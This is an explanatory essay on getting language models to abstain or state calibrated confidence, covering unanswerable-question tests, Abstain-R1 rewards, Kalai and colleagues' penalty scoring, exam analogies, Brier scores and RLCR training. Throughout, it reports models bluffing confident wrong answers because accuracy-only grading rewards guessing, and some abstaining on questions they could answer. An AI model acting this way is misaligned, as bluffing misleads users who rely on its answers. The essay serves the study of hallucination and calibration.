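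Not all of these questions are unanswerable in Backus and Little's sense. The collection also includes matters of opinion and questions about recent events, which a model with web search might well answer. The researchers count a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question, even without the words "I don't know".

The researchers tested 20 models. The rate of correct abstention ranged from almost 100% on a set of well-known unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did worse. Two of these abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the models they were developed from. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects in which the reasoning models had been trained.

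Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause. They examined models saved at successive stages of training and found that correct abstention fell after the verifiable-reward stage. That stage rewarded correct answers, and every question had one, so it never rewarded models for recognising an unanswerable question. This fits the theory's account of incentives quite well, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the choice of questions.

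The models seem to recognize unanswerable questions more often than their final answers show, since their written reasoning often expressed doubts that the answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems to some extent, but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues improved abstention with a carefully written instruction on when to abstain, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

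Small differences between models in these results may not mean much, because the replies were graded by a small language model that agreed with human graders 88% of the time. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old by now. But *Knowing When Not to Answer* (April 2026) showed that the problem remained, using a test of 2,079 questions that combine text and images. With ordinary instructions, three leading models answered nearly all of the unanswerable questions. An extreme instruction to abstain raised the score on these questions from 1% to 41%. Having several models check one another's work also increased abstention substantially but reduced accuracy, so a second adviser helped here but did not fully solve the problem.

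### Rewarding a model for recognising unanswerable questions

If the reward is part of the problem, developers could make it depend on whether the question is answerable. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this with a small language model in *Abstain-R1*. They first showed it 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with verifiable rewards on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question defines a number *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A good reply says "I don't know" and explains that *y* is undefined.

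The training program scores replies using information about which questions are answerable. It gives one point for correct formatting, and the other rewards are as follows.

| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a correct account of what is missing | 1 |
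| Unanswerable | "I don't know", without a correct account | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

A second language model judges whether the account of what is missing is correct by comparing it with a reference explanation. This guards against an adviser saying "nobody knows" without having any idea why, which simple answerability checks allow.

The scheme follows Backus and Little closely on unanswerable questions, where it rewards admissions of ignorance and gives nothing for bluffs, but it departs from them on answerable ones. In their model, with both checks in place and everyone expected to be honest, an expert who fails to answer an answerable question gets a reputation of zero whether he guesses wrong or admits ignorance. Under this scheme, the admission scores one point lower than the wrong answer, so an AI model that correctly identifies a problem as solvable but can't solve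 it should always guess.

The penalty also affects what the model should do when it isn't sure whether a question is answerable. If it has no idea of the answer but could correctly explain what would be missing if the question were unanswerable, it should abstain only when the question is more likely to be unanswerable than answerable. If its explanation would be wrong, it should abstain only when the chance that the question is unanswerable is at least 77%. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart would lose at least 0.4 points on average by always abstaining in training, so it can gain from saying "I don't know" only by learning to tell them apart. In Backus and Little's theory, this skill separates competent experts from incompetent ones.

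Liang and colleagues tested the result on about 2,900 questions. All the figures below are percentages.

| Version of the model | Right answers (answerable) | "I don't know" (answerable) | "I don't know" (unanswerable) | "I don't know" with a correct account (unanswerable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Original, with five examples in its instructions | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
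| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Trained with no penalty for wrongly abstaining | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Trained with a penalty of half a point | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| Abstain-R1 (penalty of one point) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The original model said "I don't know" twice as often to answerable questions as to unanswerable ones. After training, it said this more than three times as often to unanswerable questions as to answerable ones. It also abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, which abstained on 52.2%. Training made the model more selective, but putting five examples in the instructions produced most of the increase in abstention without any training. The original model probably scored poorly partly because it had not learned what kind of reply the examiners wanted.

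Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserved performance on answerable questions, and Abstain-R1 did get more of them right than the original model. But it got fewer right than the version trained without unanswerable questions. Out of every 1,000, that version got 675 right and 320 wrong, while Abstain-R1 got 572 right and 224 wrong and abstained on 204. So roughly half of the abstentions replaced wrong answers and half replaced right ones. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to abstain.

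Without the penalty, "I don't know" and a wrong answer earn the same on an answerable question, as in the theory. When the penalty was removed, the model abstained on 158 more of every 1,000 answerable questions. It gave 47 fewer wrong answers but also 111 fewer right ones, so it was mostly withholding answers it could have given. A developer who wants to avoid this has a good reason to depart from the theory and keep the penalty, but doing so teaches the model to guess at solvable problems that are too hard for it.

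That leaves one of the two reasons for not knowing largely unaddressed. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that a model must avoid both giving wrong answers and answering questions that nobody should answer. It finds that telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones requires a different signal from the usual measure of uncertainty about an answer. A model could therefore become good at spotting missing information but remain poor at judging whether it has solved a problem correctly.

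The gains were also much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question. On the main test, which draws on the same collections as the training examples, the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 59 percentage points. On two tests that Liang and colleagues didn't use in training, it rose by 10 points (from 30% to 40%) and 9 points (from 82% to 91%). The model may have learnt partly to recognise the kinds of flaw that the designers planted in its training questions.

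Training of this kind also requires someone to label every question as answerable or unanswerable. This is easy for a mathematics problem with a missing number but much harder for a question about the effects of a new chemical. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for these labels by giving the model the same partial credit for abstaining on any question, answerable or not.

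## A stated penalty for errors or credit for abstaining

If every abstention earns the same credit, or every error carries the same penalty, nobody has to find out which questions were answerable. The decision-maker still has to check the answers she gets, but the adviser only has to judge how likely he is to be right. Kalai and colleagues proposed this kind of scoring for language models in a September 2025 preprint and tested it in an April 2026 article in Nature.

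Kalai and colleagues attribute much of language models' bluffing to tests that count only right answers. On such a test, a model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point if it names a date at random, and no chance if it abstains. The researchers prove that abstaining is never the best reply under this marking, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one answer must have some chance of earning a point. Web search doesn't change this, because a model whose search finds nothing still does better by guessing. People bluff in exams too, but they learn outside school that inventing a birthday is embarrassing, whereas developers judge language models mainly by exams.

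Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of models' false answers to the first stage of training rather than to marking. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They prove that even if the text contains no errors, a model that can't reliably tell valid statements from invalid ones will produce some invalid ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, for example, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but a developer who picks models for their accuracy has little reason to do that.

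### When it pays to answer

Let *q* be the chance that the adviser's best answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* and abstaining earns 0, answering is worth *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average. This is more than zero when

*q* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

Now suppose that a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns *t*. Answering then earns *q* on average, so the adviser should answer when *q* > *t*. If *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), he makes the same choice under both schemes. They are the same scheme on different scales, because subtracting *t* from the scores 1, *t* and 0 and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*L*.

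| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Equivalent credit for abstaining (*t*) | Answer only if more likely to be right than | Average score for a guess with a 60% chance, under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 90% | −3.00 |

The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. Its own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the credit for abstaining, because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, the test-taker should answer when more than 75% sure.

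In the running example, any penalty above 1.5 gives the scientist's guess of "harmful" a negative expected score. But he still cares about his reputation. If the regulator expects honesty and checks his answer, bluffing raises his expected reputation from 0.33 to 0.73. If he values one point as much as raising his reputation from 0 (certainly incompetent) to 1 (certainly competent), the penalty has to exceed 2.5 to keep him honest.

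### Reject options and exam marking

The threshold rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) considers machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and may reject a doubtful pattern instead of naming it. If the penalty is 1 for an error, *d* for a rejection and zero for a correct identification, the machine should reject whenever its best guess has less than a 1 − *d* chance of being right. A rejection penalty of 0.25 therefore gives a threshold of 75%, just as a credit of 0.75 does. Chow's rule also gives the lowest possible error rate for any given rate of rejection, so only the rejection penalty is left to choose. Kalai and colleagues credit Chow with the basic idea, and they also propose telling the test-taker the penalty and putting it into the tests that developers already care about.

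Exams have used the same device for decades. Kalai and colleagues list three Indian entrance exams (JEE, NEET and GATE), the contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. The penalties in such exams are often very mild. The old SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A student who guessed blindly therefore scored

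1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0

on average, the same as for leaving the question blank. If he could rule out just one option, guessing was worth 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4, or a sixteenth of a point. In terms of the formula, *L* = 1/4 gives a threshold of 20%, and the best of five options always has at least a 20% chance. So the penalty cancelled the average gain from blind guessing, but it never gave a student who wanted the highest average score a reason to admit ignorance.

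The Association's AMC 10 and 12 contests are slightly stricter. They give 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and nothing for an error, which is a credit of 25%. A blind guess among five options is worth 1.2 points on average, so a contestant with no idea should leave the question blank. If he can rule out one option, a guess is worth 1.5 points on average, the same as a blank. Neither exam requires anything close to the 75% or 90% confidence that a decision-maker might want from an adviser.

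People also respond differently to the same penalty. Katherine Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave people practice questions from the SAT history tests. With no penalty, everyone answered every question. When she added a small penalty and presented the task as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew as much and were as confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained only part of the gap. People who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, found that when Chile removed the penalty from its university entrance test, the gap between men and women in skipped questions shrank, and so did the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates.

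A penalty therefore makes the score depend partly on the test-taker's willingness to guess. That is a defect in an exam meant to measure knowledge of history. It is less clearly a defect in a test of advisers, because knowing when to answer is part of their job. But an adviser who is too cautious given the stated penalty will still look less knowledgeable than he is.

### How benchmarks grade

Most AI benchmarks have no penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from four public leaderboards and found that nine mark replies as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two rank models on SWE-bench and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

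The exception is WildBench, in which another language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a poor reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with some faults, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. A grader that follows these instructions may well score a bluff higher than an admission of ignorance.

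Ten tests are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence in mid-2025. The wider HELM collection includes some questions to which "I don't know" is the correct reply, such as which of two people seen fleeing an explosion planted the bomb. Kalai and colleagues accept that good tests of hallucination exist, but doubt that a few can outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They therefore want the main tests to change, including SWE-bench, where a model could indicate low confidence in its repair of a program.

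How well a model appears to do on SimpleQA depends heavily on which figure is published. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed the benchmark with three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. They wanted models to get as many questions right as possible without attempting those they were unsure of. But developers often quote only accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues announced their preprint, they gave all three figures for o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, which their later article calls GPT-5-mini. The lower half of the table applies the penalties to these figures.

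| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% | 100% |
| Score with *L* = 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Score with *L* = 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Score with *L* = 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 | 0 |

o4-mini loses its lead if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.04 points, so the other model scores higher under almost any penalty.

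The last column shows that the winner, GPT-5-thinking-mini, does slightly worse than a model that says "I don't know" to everything, even at *L* = 1. It was right on 46% of the questions it answered, and with a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile only above 50% accuracy.

Rescoring like this is a little unfair to both models, because nobody had told them that errors would lose points. A student would object to learning only after an exam that the examiners had deducted points for mistakes.

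### Telling the model the price

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question itself. One version gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one, and instructs the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Another has no penalty for wrong answers and instructs the model to make its best guess. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on Google's revised version of SimpleQA, describes a prompt of the second kind, which tells models that they are playing a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers.

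Such an instruction can greatly change a model's behaviour. Kalai and colleagues reran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with a statement that there was no penalty for errors.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told there is no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
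| o4-mini, told there is no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the bare questions, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points below o4-mini's. When the researchers told it to guess, it almost never abstained, and its accuracy was 1.6 points above o4-mini's. GPT-5-mini could apparently answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini all along, but abstaining had lowered its accuracy score.

These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini could tell fairly well which questions it was likely to get wrong. It was right on 43% of the bare questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined.

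### Four leading models

The main experiment tested whether the choice of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple method in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". This works to the extent that a model gives the same answer twice when it knows the answer and different answers when it is making them up, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

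The researchers tested every model with and without the method, and with closed and open rubrics. With a closed rubric, they gave the model only the question. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, a guide to the code, explains that the researchers collected these answers once and rescored them at each penalty, because a model can't respond to a penalty it hasn't been given. With an open rubric, they asked the questions again for each penalty and stated the penalty as a credit for abstaining. A smaller trial that stated it as a penalty gave similar results.

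Each cell below shows the average score for a single answer, followed by the score with the two-answer method.

| Model | Closed, *L* = 0 | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open, *L* = 0 | Open, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
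| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method makes every model look worse on ordinary accuracy (the first column) but better in the other three columns. Each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The closed answers are the same at both penalties, so the gap between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. This shows the method's effect per 100 questions, to within one question because of rounding.

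| Model | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 32 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 3 |

For all four models, the exchange is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. Most people who rely on factual advice would probably accept that, but a developer who reports accuracy sees only the losses in the right-hand column.

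The results with an open rubric and no penalty are weaker evidence than they look. The instructions there tell the model never to abstain, so the researchers had it pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The gain of one or two points comes from having a second try. It doesn't show that a method that abstains can raise accuracy, and no result under this marking could. It does show that a developer who builds the two-answer method loses nothing on a test that openly asks for guesses, provided the model picks between its answers in this way.

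At *L* = 1, stating the penalty raised single-answer scores by 0.03 for Gemini, 0.13 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Grok and 0.07 for Claude. Using the two-answer method without stating the penalty raised scores by 0.09, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.07, respectively. Checking for agreement between answers therefore helped Gemini and GPT-5 more than stating the penalty did, and helped Grok and Claude about as much. Scores were highest when both were used.

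The models did much worse when the penalty for errors was higher. With *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, all four had negative scores when they gave single answers, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. At *L* = 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although it had been told to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues report in an extended figure that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one, but they still didn't abstain nearly enough.

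Requiring two answers to agree isn't a sufficient safeguard at these penalties either, because a model can make the same mistake twice. At *L* = 3, using the rounded figures above for the closed answers, the two-answer method raises Gemini's score from about −0.13 to 0.34 and GPT-5's from −0.83 to roughly zero. Grok and Claude stay below zero, and at *L* = 9 all four do.

This result complicates the claim that hallucination is an incentive problem. The researchers stated the right incentive in the prompt, and the models still guessed too often. One explanation, compatible with their theory, is that developers had already built these models to do well on accuracy, and an instruction in the prompt couldn't undo that. Another is that the models misjudge how likely they are to be right, in which case better incentives wouldn't be enough. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Only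 training models under different scoring rules could, and a later section covers this.

The experiment has other limits. SimpleQA contains only short factual questions. The researchers used each model's default settings and didn't adjust for cost, though the two-answer method needs three calls to the model instead of one. They didn't intend the experiment to rank the models. The guide to the code lists GPT-5.2 where the article names GPT-5, so it isn't certain which model produced the scores.

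### Who sets the price

A penalty should reflect how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies widely. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and that overstating the limit is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which any positive penalty satisfies. Anthropic has used a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets *L* at 1. Kalai and colleagues consider this arguably better than no penalty, but think a 50% threshold won't suit every case.

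The regulator in the running example could work out what penalty to set for a wrong answer. Suppose she believes whatever the scientist tells her. If he says "I don't know", she sets her limits at 0.6, and the policy is worth 0.84 if the chemical is harmful and 0.64 if it is harmless. If he says "harmful", she sets them at 1, and the policy is worth 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. Compared with "I don't know", a right answer gains her 0.16 and a wrong one loses her 0.64, so she wants him to say "harmful" only if he is more than 80% sure. For "harmless", the gain is 0.36 and the loss is 0.84, so 70% is enough, which means that even a single question can need a different penalty for each answer.

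Someone who designs a test for thousands of users can't do this calculation for each of them. Kalai and colleagues argue in their preprint that the designer doesn't need to. The threshold can be somewhat arbitrary or even random as long as the question states it, because the test then measures whether the model adjusts to the stated penalty. They call this skill behavioural calibration. A single model can be the best at every stated penalty. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model will do best when it is high and a bold one when it is low, and no model can be best at every penalty unless it is always right. In a talk on this work, co-author Santosh Vempala likewise said the target could change with the context.

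This is a good answer to the complaint that any particular penalty is unfair to some developer. It doesn't settle which penalties a leaderboard should include or how to combine them, and the choice can affect the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 came last of the four models on accuracy, but second when the researchers rescored the same answers with a penalty of 1. When they told the models about that penalty beforehand, it came last again. A very high credit for abstaining, such as 90% of a point, may also weaken an adviser's reason to look for the answer, since he can earn it by doing nothing.

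### From the test to ordinary use

People who ask a chatbot a question hardly ever tell it how sure it should be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and say it makes closed rubrics closer to real use. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the bare questions but on 1.5% of the same questions when told that errors carried no penalty, so its behaviour under one instruction would have been a poor guide to its behaviour under another. A developer could do well on open rubrics with a model that follows every stated threshold but bluffs when none is given.

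A closed test with a penalty would catch such a model. It could also check whether a model recognises for itself that a question about a lift matters more than one about an acronym. Kalai and colleagues think such tests would be useful, although the designers would have to decide how harmful each error was, which they can avoid doing with open rubrics. Open and closed tests measure different things, and a decision-maker who never states a penalty for errors should give more weight to the closed test.

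Alternatively, the company that deploys a model could state the confidence threshold on its users' behalf. The preprint suggests putting it in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. A hospital could then set a threshold of 90% and a quiz website could set none. But all four leading models fell well short of following the 90% instruction, so a hospital that relied on it would get a more cautious model, though not one whose answers were right 90% of the time.

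Much advice also doesn't divide into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. An adviser can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the question means or say "I would guess". Kalai and colleagues mention biographies, which may contain one false statement or twenty, and ambiguous questions that only the person asking can clarify. They call their three categories a "false trichotomy" but defend them as an improvement on marking answers only as right or wrong.

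Using only three categories also loses some of what an adviser knows. Suppose the scientist thinks there is a 79% chance that the chemical is harmful, and the regulator has set the scoring so that he should answer only above 80%. He says "I don't know", she leaves her limits at 0.6, and the policy is worth 0.80 on average. If he had told her "79%", she would have set her limits at 0.79, and the policy would have been worth 0.83 on average.

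## Asking for a probability and scoring it

Thresholds of 80% for "harmful" and 70% for "harmless" suit the regulator, but a doctor who treats people living near the factory might want different ones. If the scientist states a probability, each can decide what to do without the scientist having to know what either would lose from a mistake. But he needs a reason to report the probability he believes rather than one that makes him sound better informed.

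### Why a squared penalty makes honesty pay

The best-known way to give him that reason is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Let *r* be the probability the adviser states, and let *g* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. He loses (*g* − *r*)² points. If he believes the event has probability *p*, he expects to lose

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

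His report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero if he reports *p* and positive otherwise, so he loses least by telling the truth. The table shows this for the scientist who thinks there is a 60% chance that the chemical is harmful.

| Report | Points lost if harmful | Points lost if harmless | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

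Exaggerating lowers the scientist's score by 0.16 points on average, the square of the 0.4 by which he exaggerated. If the regulator believes him, the value of her policy falls by the same amount, because that value is 1 minus the squared gap between her limits and the truth. A scientist rewarded by the Brier score therefore has the same interest in the policy as she does.

Squaring the distance between *r* and *g* removes the adviser's incentive to exaggerate. If he lost the unsquared distance and believed the probability was 60%, he would lose 0.48 on average by reporting 60% but only 0.40 by reporting 100%. Statisticians call a score proper if honest reporting always gives the lowest average loss. The logarithmic score is also proper. With this score, the adviser loses −ln *r* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *r*) if it doesn't, so the loss has no upper limit.

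### Every threshold at once

Suppose now that the adviser gives an answer and states his confidence *r* that it is right, so that *g* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the scheme with credit for abstaining, a right answer earned 1, abstaining earned *t* and a wrong answer earned 0. Instead of announcing *t*, the decision-maker could pick it at random between 0 and 1 after hearing him. She treats his reply as an answer if *r* is greater than *t* and as an abstention otherwise. Averaged over all values of *t*, his score is

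∫₀ʳ *g* d*t* + ∫ᵣ¹ *t* d*t* = *gr* + (1 − *r*²)/2.

Because *g* is either 0 or 1, *g*² is the same as *g*, and the average equals

1/2 + 1/2[*g* − (*g* − *r*)²].

The part in square brackets is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. So asking for a probability and scoring it this way is like setting every threshold at once. An adviser who is 60% sure and says so gets 0.68 on average. If he claims to be certain instead, he gets 0.60. He loses the 0.08 at thresholds between 60% and 100%, where he answers although abstaining would have earned him more.

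Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same result on a scale from −1 to 1. They also tried the more direct method of giving a small language model a random threshold with each training question. The threshold had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. It did much better when they trained it to state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards.

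The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight, so its users still have to decide which ones matter. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that under any weighting that includes every threshold, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state one's true confidence in it. A hospital could therefore put more weight on high thresholds. In their experiments, scores weighted this way generally produced less overconfident models.

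The weights are easy to change by accident. At any single threshold, a credit of *t* for abstaining and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for errors lead to the same decision. But the penalty version stretches the scale at high thresholds, so those thresholds count for more in the average. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) gives the resulting formula, in which an answer with confidence *r* scores *r* if right and *r* + ln(1 − *r*) if wrong. A mistake at 60% confidence loses about 0.3 points and a mistake at 99% loses about 3.6, so one very confident error can cancel the gains from several right answers.

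### Training models to state their confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train language models called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it and states its confidence. The reward is *g* − (*g* − *r*)², where *g* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *r* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. At full confidence, the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. At zero confidence, it is 0 in both cases.

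A model that states its true chance of being right, *p*, can expect a reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². It therefore always gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

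They also tried keeping the point for correctness but doubling the Brier penalty. An honest answer then has a negative expected reward whenever the model is less than 50% sure. On one set of questions, this training gave an accuracy of 53% on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for training on correctness alone. Some of the models that Tan and colleagues trained on badly designed rewards ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

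Under RLCR, a model has no reason to decline to answer, because the expected reward for a guess with an honest confidence is never below zero. The model therefore gives its best guess to every question, however unsure it is, and the user has to decide which confidences are too low to act on.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, in two runs. In one, they used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which come with several paragraphs and require the model to combine facts from two of them. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. In the other run, they used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They compared RLCR with ordinary verifiable-reward training and with a method that takes more compute, in which a second model learns to predict when the first will be right.

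The table gives accuracy, which is the share of answers that were right, and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. For the second model, it shows the better of two versions. "Other subjects" means six question sets for the HotpotQA run and five for the mathematics run, both including SimpleQA.

| Training questions | Method | Right, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Right, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
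|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary training | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary training and a second model | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics | None | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary training | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary training and a second model | 72.9% | 10 | 52.5% | 27 |
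| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |
| Mathematics | RLCR after worked examples | 72.2% | 8 | 43.8% | 18 |

On the subjects used in training, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and greatly reduced the calibration error. On other subjects, ordinary training made the model's confidence less reliable than before training, whereas RLCR made it more reliable. But a gap of 21 or 25 points is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the model sometimes expressed high confidence in several contradictory answers. The version that was first trained on worked examples of uncertainty analysis was the best calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy there was almost 9 points lower than that of the model with ordinary training.

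Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers asked the ordinarily trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 37 to 34. The RLCR model's error was 3 with the analysis and 9 when they told it to skip that step.

Wu and colleagues used the same reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA. Its calibration error was 46 points, down from 82 before training. They describe this as on a par with much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (45) and Grok 4 (31), although GPT-5's error was 10. The small model answered 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of 46 points means it was still far too confident. Some of the caution it learnt in mathematics carried over to a new subject, but not enough for users to rely on the probabilities it gave.

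### Calibrated on average but hard to use

A model can achieve a low calibration error by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time, even though this doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. In the HotpotQA run, this figure was 50% after ordinary training and 69% after RLCR.

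*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. RLCR reduced the model's calibration error but didn't make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

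They trace the problem to the model's behavior before training. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that a model produces, so a model that almost never says "30%" has little chance to learn when it should. This may explain why, in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a larger Qwen3 model's average confidence stayed at 91–93% throughout training with an RLCR-style reward, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. However, those runs had received little tuning.

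Wang and colleagues' remedy is to show the model examples with a wide range of confidences before RLCR begins. The model attempts each question 50 times, and they set the confidence for each attempt halfway between the overall success rate and the result of that attempt (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right attempts get a confidence of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. They report that this improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers under five training methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

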